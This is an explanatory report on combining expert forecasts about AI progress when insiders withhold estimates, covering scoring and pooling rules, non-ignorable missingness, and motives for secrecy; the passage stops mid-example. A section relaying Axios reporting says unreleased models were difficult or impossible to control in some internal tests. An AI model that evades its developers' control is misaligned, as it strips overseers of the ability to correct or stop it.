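# Aggregating expert forecasts about AI capabilities when strong forecasters withhold their estimates

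## How forecasts are combined, and what it means for one to be missing

A pooled forecast combines several people's forecasts into one, using a mean, a median or some other rule. People pool forecasts about elections, epidemics, economic growth and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments want to know how capable the next models will be. In AI, many of the people who know most work under confidentiality agreements, trade on what they know, or decline to answer. Their estimates are missing from the pool, and anyone who relies on a pooled AI forecast has to decide how much that matters.

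### One question and the people who could answer it

At the end of 2024, forecasters could ask what score the best AI model would reach on FrontierMath by December 31, 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark that compares models on a fixed set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score at the time was 2%, which rose to 24% when results for OpenAI's o3 came out.

AI Digest, an AI education project, included the question in an online survey. The 421 participants gave a median answer of 40%, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. The best score at the deadline was 40.7%. Other people answered on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from anyone who registers and displays a pooled forecast. An early snapshot of its question *What will be the best performance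 on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) has only 15 forecasters, with a median of 65.7%.

A third group bet money in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, had a contract on a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by the same date. Struct's *AI model scores 90% on FrontierMath benchmark in 2025*, a copy of the trading data, lists 365 traders and about 191,000 dollars in volume, which is small for an industry that handles billions of dollars a month. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), over 80% of Polymarket's volume is in sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections.

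Surveys, platforms and markets of this kind are public venues, where anyone can see the forecasts or prices. But some of the people best placed to answer were elsewhere. OpenAI's staff had o3's score before the public did. Outside testers can also have information early. On November 9, 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published observations about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that dated from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. An investment fund with shares in AI companies may well employ an analyst who estimates benchmark scores to guide its trades. Companies, funds and reports for paying clients are private venues, whose forecasts outsiders cannot see. In this report, an insider is someone with non-public information about an AI company's models or plans.

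### Scoring a forecast

Judging whether a missing forecast makes the pool worse requires a measure of forecast quality. The usual measures apply to probability forecasts, in which a person gives a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that an event happens. The FrontierMath question calls for such a forecast if it asks whether the best score will be above 52%. The lower quartile in the Metaculus snapshot was 52%, so the pooled forecast gave about a 75% chance of a higher score, but the best score did not exceed 52%.

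The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − x)²

For the forecast of 75%, this gives (0.75 − 0)² = 0.56. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.09. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Conventions vary, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) adds the squared errors for both outcomes and reverses the sign, so the 75% forecast would score −1.125 there.

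The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The forecast of 75% left 25% for "no", so its score is ln(0.25) = −1.39, while the forecast of 30% scores ln(0.70) = −0.36. The two measures differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% would have had a Brier score of 0.98, less than twice the penalty for 75%. Its logarithmic score would have been −4.61, more than three times as bad as the score for 75%, and a forecast of 100% would have scored minus infinity.

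Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Neyman describes a simple scheme without this property, which pays people the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming to be certain, so they have an incentive to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.21 for honesty and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

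A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill. Even if a person's 75% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one in four of those events will not happen, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

### Rules for pooling

Francis Galton showed in 1907 that the simple average of a crowd's guesses could be more accurate than the individual guesses. Mervyn Stone gave the idea its modern form in 1961 by taking weighted averages of whole probability distributions (reviewed in McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019, *Aggregating predictions from experts*). The table applies the main rules to three forecasts from Neyman's example: 10%, 25% and 70%. Several of the rules use log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which 50% is zero, 0% is minus infinity and 100% is plus infinity.

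| Rule | Formula | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 35% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 25% |
| Average of log-odds | L = (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n, converted back to a probability | 31% |
| Accuracy-weighted mean | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 49%, if the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
| Extremized log-odds | L₀ + d × (L − L₀), converted back to a probability | 64%, if the base rate is 10% and d is 2 |

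In the last row, L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate, the probability that forecasters would give before seeing any specific evidence.

The rule for combining forecasts determines how much one confident forecaster can move the pooled forecast. Suppose the third forecaster learns something and goes from 70% to 99%. The median stays at 25%, the mean rises from 35% to 45%, and the average of log-odds rises from 31% to 61%. Averaging log-odds therefore makes the best use of what the third forecaster knows if they are right, but it also distorts the pooled forecast most if they are merely overconfident.

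Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an extreme case. Two experts face a yes/no question with a base rate of 50%. One has no further information and says 50%, while the other has learned the answer and says 0% or 100%. The mean is 25% or 75%, which is 25 percentage points off even though one expert knew the answer. Without that expert, the mean would be 50%.

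No rule for combining forecasts is correct in general. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each one gives the right probability. The mean is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases and only one applies, as when two people read an ambiguous question differently. Averaging the log-odds is right when both people report the same evidence. Multiplying the odds is right when they have independent evidence and started from the same 50% base rate. For forecasts of 30% and 80%, these rules give 55%, 57% and 63%. Whoever runs the pool rarely knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

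Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from the base rate because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Neyman explains it with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each gives a 2/3 chance that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is the right pooled forecast. If they saw different flips, they have more evidence between them than either has alone, and the right pooled forecast is 3/4, but any average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

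*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves more generally that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different amounts of information, but it can still harm. Neyman cites tests on real forecasts in which doubling the distance in log-odds (d = 2) worked well.

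The base rate matters as much as the size of the push. Doubling raises the combined forecast from the three in the table from 31% to 64% if the base rate is 10%, but lowers it to 16% if the base rate is 50%. New AI capabilities often have no agreed base rate, which is a good reason to be careful with extremized AI forecasts.

Accuracy weighting requires a record for each forecaster. In Roger Cooke's method, the best-known version, experts give probability distributions for quantities, and those whose distributions match the observed values get more weight. Experts below a chosen standard get a weight of zero. McAndrew and colleagues report that elaborate schemes have brought only marginal improvements over equal weights. Accuracy weighting also cannot assign weights to people who have never submitted a forecast, since they have no record.

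### What makes a forecaster strong

For pooling, a strong forecaster is someone whose forecast would improve the pool. People judge strength in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A superforecaster is someone selected for a track record of high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments or on a forecasting platform. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments funded by US intelligence in the early 2010s. Most questions in those tournaments concerned world politics and economics, so being a superforecaster is evidence of good general judgment but little evidence of knowledge about machine learning.

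Domain knowledge does not guarantee accuracy either. McAndrew and colleagues find support in the literature for the view that experts forecast better than novices, but they also find cases in which a large crowd of novices did about as well. Experts and novices can give quite different answers to the same AI question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median AI expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

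Private information is different again, because it can make an otherwise mediocre forecaster unbeatable on one question without helping on the next. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test results can say whether it passed without good calibration or a broad view of the field. The advantage also shrinks as other forecasters approach the right answer. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, the market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point implied about a 16% chance that a model would reach 80% on the benchmark's hardest tier by the end of 2026. A later price, in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, was 98.9%. Whatever caused the rise, someone who had seen the decisive results early would have improved the pooled forecast a great deal when it was at 16%, but hardly at all once it had reached 98.9%.

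The same person can be an expert, a superforecaster and someone with private information, but a survey with plenty of experts and superforecasters may still include no one with private information. In the FrontierMath survey, 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them had seen anything unpublished.

### Missing forecasts

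A withheld forecast is an estimate that a person holds, or could easily form, but does not submit to a public venue. A forecast can also be missing for only one question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to the 2026 AI Digest survey, lets people answer whichever questions they like, so someone can forecast AI revenue and skip the benchmark they work on. McAndrew and colleagues list missing predictions among the major challenges in combining forecasts.

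How much a missing forecast matters depends on why the forecaster did not give one. Suppose a factory canteen asks its 200 workers to rate the food from 0 to 10. The 100 day workers would rate it 8 on average and the 100 night workers 4, so the true average is 6. Eighty day workers return the form but only 20 night workers do, because the collection box is in an office that closes early. Within each shift, the workers who return the form like the food as much as those who don't, so the returned forms average 8 for the day shift and 4 for the night shift. The average of all the returned forms is 7.2 instead of 6. But the canteen knows how many people work each shift, so it can weight the two shifts equally and get the true average, (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. Absence like this is called ignorable because known traits explain it and, among people with the same traits, it is unrelated to what they would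 have said.

Now suppose that the box is open all night. Half of the night workers would rate the food 6 and the other half 2, but those who would rate it 2 have stopped coming to the canteen, where the forms are. All 20 forms from the night shift therefore have a rating of 6. Counting the shifts equally now gives (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, and nothing on the returned forms shows that this is wrong. The missing answers are non-ignorable because, even among people with the same known traits, whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself.

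In symbols, let R be 1 if a person submits a forecast and 0 if not, let F be the forecast they hold, and let T be their known traits, such as employer, occupation and years of experience. Absence is ignorable if

P(R = 1 | F, T) = P(R = 1 | T)

and non-ignorable if the chance of taking part still varies with F once T is fixed. Statisticians call closely related conditions "missing at random" and "missing not at random".

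Forecasts about AI can be missing for reasons unrelated to what the forecaster knows, or because of what the forecaster knows. If engineers at AI companies skip surveys because they are busy, the engineers who do reply can stand in for them. But if an engineer keeps quiet because they have just watched an unreleased model pass the threshold in question, a colleague in the same job who answers freely because they haven't seen the result is a poor substitute. Giving that colleague more weight only increases the influence of uninformed forecasts.

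A strict confidentiality rule may stop every employee of a company from giving a forecast, whatever they have seen. Whether a forecast is missing then does not depend on what it would have been, among people with that employer, so the absence is ignorable by the definition. But the remedy from the canteen example can't be used here, because it needs at least a few forms from the night shift, and none of the company's employees has given a forecast.

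## Why informed AI forecasters keep their estimates private

Confidentiality rules are the most obvious reason people with inside knowledge stay out of public forecasts, but some also keep quiet to make money, avoid speeding up AI, protect their reputation or save time. Anyone who relies on a pooled forecast needs to know which reasons apply, because a busy person may skip a survey whatever they expect, while someone afraid of starting a race will hide only a forecast of fast progress.

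### Confidentiality at work

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, and that "broad confidentiality agreements" stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the company. Five of the thirteen still worked at an AI company, and four of those five signed anonymously. The letter was about warnings, but an agreement broad enough to block them will often block forecasts too.

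Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In a thread that simeon_c started on the forum LessWrong, he explained that he had refused to take on new obligations when he left, giving up equity that would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. According to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he was refusing a non-disparagement clause, which would have barred him from criticising the company, and the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. He could therefore criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

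Others in the thread disagreed about how much such agreements matter. One had signed OpenAI's at least three times, for short visits and a month of work, and thought them reasonable because they did not cover anything learned elsewhere. Another had met many people who said almost nothing because they were unsure what they were allowed to say. A third thought that trade secrets could explain why some people have surprising "timelines" (forecasts of when AI will reach some level) that they can't talk about.

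An informed forecaster's probability can reveal a trade secret. If public forecasters give a model a 16% chance of passing some threshold by the end of the year, and an engineer at an AI company gives it 99%, other people can guess what the engineer has seen.

Sharing a forecast can get an employee in trouble even if it reveals nothing technical. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI also objected to his telling outsiders that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, would probably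 become a government project. OpenAI has disputed much of what he says about his departure, but if his account is right, sharing a forecast about politics counted against him.

The clearest evidence that confidentiality removes forecasts from a pool comes from a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part. In explaining why they did not treat every fast respondent as careless, they mention that "several panel members waive questions due to insider information". These missing forecasts are non-ignorable if they depend on what each panellist has seen.

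Withholding insiders' estimates can make the pooled forecast too high or too low, depending on what the insiders know. An engineer has to keep quiet about a failed training run as well as a successful one. Companies' internal models are usually better than their public ones, but outsiders already expect the next model to be an improvement, so the pooled forecast is too low only if the hidden results are better than they expect.

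### How far ahead insiders can be

Recent reporting suggests that the hidden results are better. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Mills also reports that the models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field.

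One of those breakthroughs is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used a research version of Claude, which the company has not released, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or to help substantially, by 2040. The median expert said 60%, and a quarter said less than 30%. If the proof settles the question, a forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16 and one of 30% has a score of 0.49. Nobody could have known about the proof in 2025. But if the panel had answered again just before the announcement, a mathematician who had checked the proof could have said 99% and scored 0.0001.

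Mills's sources did not put a number on the gap, such as a benchmark score or a lead in months. They may also be unrepresentative, since employees alarmed by a model are more likely to talk to a reporter than colleagues who find it unremarkable. For comparison, METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 were almost seven weeks old when they came out. A lead of that length is decisive for a question that closes this month but nearly worthless for one about 2035. The lead would grow if companies kept their best models for internal use only, which Mills reports people at both companies are debating.

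A wide gap can also make an insider's forecast lower than everyone else's. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Mills that it may hold back even when doing so is costly. If forecasters are asked to predict the best score by any publicly available model, outsiders will probably extend the recent trend, but an employee who knows that the company has shelved its next release will expect a lower score. The same employee will expect a higher score than outsiders do if the question also covers unreleased models.

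### Estimates that are worth money

An accurate forecast can be very profitable as long as few other investors share it. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay forecasting that AGI would arrive soon, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said in an interview at the time. He hired Carl Shulman, a well-known AI forecaster, as director of research. Goldman reports that the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and was managing more than $1.5 billion by October.

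Aschenbrenner's case shows that someone can both publish a forecast and trade on it. Traders have a reason to keep quiet while they are buying, because publicity could raise the price they pay. Once they have bought, they benefit if other people come to share their view. A broad thesis about AGI can also attract investors to a fund, so the fund has more reason to protect its detailed estimates. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and many investors panicked and sold AI shares. Aschenbrenner and Shulman, who had already been following DeepSeek, judged that the market was overreacting and bought. Their judgement reached some other investors privately. A big technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

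Secrecy also protects traders from their rivals. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that Aschenbrenner's fund had grown to $45 billion and borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When AI shares fell in July 2026, rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. The fund lost 67% that month and was left with $10 billion, though it was still up 80% on the year. Roytburg does not say how the rivals found out, but the more precisely a fund publishes its forecasts, the easier it is to guess what it owns.

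Traders' absence from public venues is non-ignorable, meaning that it depends on what they would have forecast. Someone who agrees with the market price has nothing to trade on and so loses nothing by publishing, but someone who expects more or less than the market does has a reason to hide their forecast. Aschenbrenner's fund bet mainly on the growth of AI, and if most well-informed traders do the same, the pool of public forecasts is mainly missing high ones. Few of those traders will be current employees of AI companies, who risk punishment if they trade on inside information.

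Forecasters can also sell their estimates to clients, who pay partly to know something their competitors don't. There is little evidence on how much forecasting this keeps private. FutureSearch sells AI tools for research and forecasting, yet it gives away its own forecast of when AI will be able to do most cognitive work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares that forecast with those of Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others. A free answer to a famous question is good advertising, and such a company would more naturally charge for answers to narrow questions, such as what a particular model will cost next spring. Which forecasts stay private would then depend on what clients ask, with no obvious bias towards fast or slow progress.

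### The dispute over publishing timelines

Some people keep their timelines private because they think publishing them would make AI arrive sooner. Someone who attended a confidential talk about AI in 2018 later recalled that the hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this quiet. The hosts were afraid other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, without concluding that it was dangerous.

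One argument for keeping forecasts private is that they draw attention to AI. An investor who hears that AGI is five years away, and is not worried about it, may put money into AI companies. Another is that explaining a forecast can reveal how to make progress. If a researcher expects fast progress because two techniques will work well together, saying so invites someone to combine them. Even a number given without reasons can prompt others to work out what the forecaster knows. Defenders of secrecy point to the US Space Shuttle. The official claim that it would save money was implausible, so Soviet planners assumed it had a secret purpose and built a copy. If there had been such a purpose, they might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew.

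Critics reply that forecasters can publish a probability distribution without the technical reasons, and say roughly how much of it rests on reasons they won't share. They also argue that withholding estimates does harm. Governments have to plan using the forecasts of people who know less, and safety researchers may choose projects that will take too long. Outsiders can't check the private reasoning, so mistakes go uncorrected, and they can't tell whether a forecaster has secret evidence or none. Critics add that a forecaster who might easily be wrong has less to fear from publishing, because mistaken reasoning about how to build AGI wouldn't much help anyone build it.

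Aschenbrenner's essay is the closest thing to a test of the argument for silence. Investors shared it eagerly, as advocates of silence would expect, but so did policymakers and national security officials. A longtime expert on AI governance told Goldman that its content "was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". If so, the companies best able to speed up AI learned little from the essay, though outsiders learned a lot. Some researchers worried about AI risk thought Aschenbrenner had sold out, while others were glad he had spread predictions they agreed with. We can't tell how much of the later investment in AI would have happened without the essay.

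Forecasters had a stronger case for hiding their timelines in 2018, when few investors had heard of AGI. That case is weak now that the heads of AI companies discuss their own timelines in public, but the case for hiding an unpublished technique is about as strong as ever.

Some forecasters keep short timelines private because they worry that sharing them will start a race. People who expect AGI in 2060 have little reason to worry about this, so long timelines are overrepresented and the pooled forecast puts AGI too late.

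### Reputation and time

A precise forecast can turn out to be clearly wrong, and people who publicized it may find it harder to get a hearing the next time. FutureSearch observes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. The forecasters in its comparison have revised their timelines in public. Kokotajlo and several others moved theirs later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Good forecasters should respond to evidence this way, but critics can easily make these revisions look like indecision.

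Whether a forecast is embarrassing depends on the forecaster's colleagues. Many academics remember the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply after the field had promised too much, and for years they regarded short timelines as hype. At a company whose staff expect AGI within three years, it may be just as awkward to say 2050. Forecasters who worry about their reputations withhold estimates that would surprise their colleagues, whether the timelines are short or long, and this shifts the combined forecast towards the conventional view.

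Forecasting also takes time, and most experts have better-paid work to do. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 for about twelve surveys over a year. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and so earns about $227 an hour. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and take 90 minutes, so they earn about $56 an hour. The experts' rate is good by most standards, but Kokotajlo's equity came to roughly $1 million for each of his two years at OpenAI, about 500 times the panel's annual payment to an expert.

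When forecasters don't respond because they lack time, their absence can mostly be ignored if we account for employer and seniority, since how busy people are then has little to do with what they expect from AI. It may still distort an unweighted pool. If employees of AI companies are busier than professors and expect faster progress, a pool with too few of them will produce a forecast of progress that is too slow. Giving more weight to the employees who do respond would correct this, but it would not correct most of the distortions described above.

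### Who speaks up

The heads of AI companies share their forecasts much more freely than their staff do. Murphy and colleagues compared their panel's answers with the leaders' public predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert on the panel gave only a 23% chance to the 2030 scenario closest to those predictions.

Leaders have good commercial reasons to talk. Investors are more likely to fund a company if they believe its product will transform the economy, and talented engineers are more likely to join if they believe the work will be historic. Leaders can also decide what is confidential, whereas employees have to ask. In Mills's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used his own name to promote a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, while employees who feared that executives would choose profits over safety spoke to her anonymously.

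A forecaster who has a motive to speak can still be right. Altman and Amodei have seen their companies' unreleased models, but they also benefit when people expect fast progress. A listener can't tell from the forecast alone how much it reflects what they have seen and how much it reflects that incentive.

Some people speak out to warn the public, and they too are more likely to expect fast progress than those who stay silent. Kokotajlo gave up most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI. A colleague who thought dangerous AI was forty years away would have had far less reason to do so.

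Public statements of this kind seldom enter a pooled forecast directly, because platforms such as Metaculus pool only the forecasts people submit. They do influence the people who submit forecasts, some of whom will believe a chief executive while others dismiss the same statement as a sales pitch.

In the table, "too slow" means that the pooled forecast underestimates AI progress, and "too fast" that it overestimates it.

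| Motive | Does taking part depend on the forecast? | Likely effect on the pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *To stay silent* | | |
| Confidentiality rule for all staff | No, among people with the same employer | Too slow if staff have seen better results than outsiders expect |
| Confidentiality about one result | Yes, if the result changes what people expect | Too slow if the result is good, too fast if it is bad |
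| Trading | Yes, people who disagree with the market hide their forecasts | Too slow if most of them are buying AI shares |
| Selling to clients | Mostly no, it depends on what clients ask | No clear direction |
| Fear of speeding up AI | Yes, it affects people who expect fast progress | Too slow |
| Reputation | Yes, unusual forecasts go missing | Closer to the conventional view |
| Lack of time or pay | Mostly no, once we know employer and seniority | Too slow if company staff are the busiest, but weighting can help |
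| *To speak* | | |
| Fundraising and recruitment | Yes, forecasts of fast progress attract money and staff | Too fast, if participants believe the leaders |
| Warning the public | Yes, people who think danger is near speak up | Too fast, if others stay silent |

More rows point to "too slow" than to "too fast", but that doesn't settle the overall direction, because nobody has measured how many people each motive affects, and one engineer with a decisive test result can matter more than a hundred professors who are too busy to give estimates.

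### People who never made a forecast

Some people missing from a forecasting pool have never made an estimate. An engineer may look at an unreleased model's results every day without ever asking what the best public score will be on December 31. This still counts as a withheld forecast if the engineer could easily make one, and making one usually doesn't take long. The experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel took a median of 44 minutes to answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing, or about eight minutes a question.

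Other people give no estimate because they have nothing to add. The same panel was asked to estimate what share of revenue from new drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. If a chip designer who has never thought about drug development skips that question, they aren't withholding anything, and the pooled forecast is no worse without them.

A trader who has bet millions on an estimate certainly has one, but will want to be paid for revealing it or to wait until the trade is over. An engineer who has never made a forecast may give one if asked, provided the employer allows it. When a famous scientist declines to give a date for AGI, it is harder to tell whether the scientist has a date in mind and is afraid of looking foolish, or has never tried to work one out.

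## What missing forecasters do to the pooled forecast

Some people consult pooled forecasts to learn what experts believe, perhaps because they study the profession or want to show that its worries deserve attention. Others want the most accurate forecast they can get, whether or not it represents expert opinion. Missing forecasters can make a pool useless for either purpose while barely affecting its usefulness for the other.

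Suppose 1,000 experts forecast whether an AI model will pass some test by December. Five of them work at a company whose unreleased model has already passed, and they say 99%. The other 995 say 60% on average. If the five withhold their forecasts, the mean is 60%, compared with 60.2% for all 1,000. The 60% figure measures average expert opinion very accurately, but it omits the only evidence that settles the question, which is that a model has already passed.

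Now suppose that nobody has inside information and the 1,000 experts again average 60%, but the 300 most enthusiastic, who average 80%, don't reply. The other 700 average 51%, so the survey understates expert opinion by almost nine points. The missing replies matter much less to someone who only wants to know what will happen, because the 300 had read the same papers as everyone else.

### Measuring what experts believe

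For the average opinion, simple algebra gives the exact size of the error. As before, R is 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, and F is the forecast a person holds. Let p be the response rate, which is the average of R. The participants' mean is the average of R × F over the whole population, divided by p, because multiplying by R removes the forecasts of people who stayed out. Subtracting everyone's mean gives

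participants' mean − everyone's mean = average(R × F) / p − average(F) = covariance(R, F) / p

The covariance is average(R × F) − p × average(F). It is zero if people with high forecasts take part as often as people with low ones, positive if they take part more often, and negative if less often. In the canteen with the office that closed early, the average of R × F was 3.6, half the workers replied, and the true average rating was 6. The covariance was therefore 3.6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.6. Dividing this by the response rate of 0.5 gives 1.2, which is how far the average rating on the returned forms was above the true average.

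The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote this in a form that makes the causes easier to see. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error is

correlation between R and F × √((1 − p) / p) × standard deviation of F

The correlation measures how selective participation is, the square root depends only on the response rate, and the standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree. The formula holds whatever the reasons people stay out, as long as those who reply report what they believe.

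If a survey has a response rate of 7%, a correlation of −0.05 between replying and the forecast, and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the square root is √(0.93/0.07), or 3.65, and the error is −0.05 × 3.65 × 20, or about −3.6 points. Quite a modest difference in how often each group replies can produce this correlation. For example, if the survey invites 5,000 sceptics who would say 30% and 5,000 enthusiasts who would say 70%, the true average is 50%. If 414 sceptics and 286 enthusiasts reply, the response rates are 8.3% and 5.7%, and the participants' mean is 46.3%.

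Inviting more people does not correct the mean if response rates stay the same. With 100,000 invitations and 7,000 replies, the mean is still 46.3%, because the formula includes neither number. The larger survey is more misleading, because the usual margin of error around the wrong mean shrinks from about 1.5 points to 0.5. Meng describes this paradox as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". By Meng's calculation of effective sample size, the smaller survey's 700 replies are worth about as much as 30 replies from a random sample in which everyone answers.

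Raising the response rate reduces the error, but only slowly, provided the extra replies don't make the sample more selective. At the same correlation, the survey would have to raise its response rate from 7% to 23% to halve the error. Halving the correlation would have the same effect, so an organiser might do better to follow up with the kinds of people who tend not to reply than to send everyone another reminder.

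Nobody can calculate the correlation from the replies, because everyone who replied has R = 1. Pollsters can calculate it after an election. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to the survey. Even a correlation this small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In the AI example, a correlation of −0.005 would reduce the error from 3.6 points to 0.4, but AI experts may not resemble voters in this respect. Nor can we calculate the experts' correlation later, because the December result will show only whether the model passed the test, not what the other 9,300 people would have forecast.

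The formula applies to means, but AI surveys usually report medians. However, the share of experts who forecast below a given number is also a mean, of ones and zeros, so the formula gives the error in that share. If experts fall into two camps, a small error in the share can move the median a long way. Among the 10,000 experts above, the camps are the same size, so the median is halfway between them, at 50%. Among the 700 who replied, 59% are sceptics and the median is 30%, an error of 20 points compared with less than four for the mean.

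### Losing evidence

The accuracy of the most accurate possible pooled forecast depends less on how many forecasters are missing than on whether they have evidence that the participants lack. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model this mathematically by treating each question as a large pile of small pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it. Each forecaster sees only part of the pile, adds up the evidence in that part, and gives the probability of the event based on that sum.

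The model measures a forecaster's information by δ, the share of the pile they have seen. The total for the whole pile follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecaster's own total, X, has variance δ. The part they have not seen has variance 1 − δ, so their forecast is

Φ(X / √(1 − δ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Someone who has seen nothing says 50%. As δ approaches 1, the forecast approaches 0% or 100% and is always right.

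How much a pooled forecast suffers when a forecaster withholds an estimate depends on how much of their evidence nobody else in the pool has seen. The same forecaster can therefore add a lot to one pool and nothing to another. Suppose public forecasters have together seen 30% of the relevant evidence. Someone who could combine all their evidence would be on the right side of 50% about 68% of the time. If an insider has seen a different 30%, adding their evidence raises this to 78%. If the public forecasters have already seen two thirds of the insider's evidence, it rises only to 72%, and if they have seen all of it, the insider adds nothing.

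These figures assume that someone can combine the evidence itself, but whoever runs the pool sees only the forecasts, and different evidence can produce the same forecasts. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives an example with a base rate of 50% and three clues, each of which points the right way three times in four. One expert sees clues 1 and 2, and another sees clues 2 and 3. Suppose clue 2 conflicts with the other two. Each expert then sees two conflicting clues and forecasts 50%. The right forecast from all three clues is 25% if clue 2 points to "yes" and 75% if it points to "no". No pooling rule can tell these cases apart, because the experts give the same forecasts in both.

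Adding a third expert who has seen only clue 2 would solve the problem. If this person says 75%, clue 2 must point to "yes", so clues 1 and 3 point to "no", and the right forecast is 25%. The third expert has less evidence than either of the others and none that is new, but leaving them out makes the pooled forecast wrong by 25 percentage points. Adding them only helps if whoever runs the pool knows who has seen which clue, and they rarely do. In real pools, the absences that harm the forecast are mostly those of people who have evidence the others lack.

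### Eleven forecasters

Losing a confident forecaster affects some pooling rules more than others, because the rules respond so differently to that person's estimate. In one example, an event has a base rate of 50%, and eleven forecasters have independent evidence about it. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Ten weak forecasters each have evidence with a ratio of 1.2, which raises their estimates from 50% to 55%. One strong forecaster has evidence with a ratio of 6 and says 86%.

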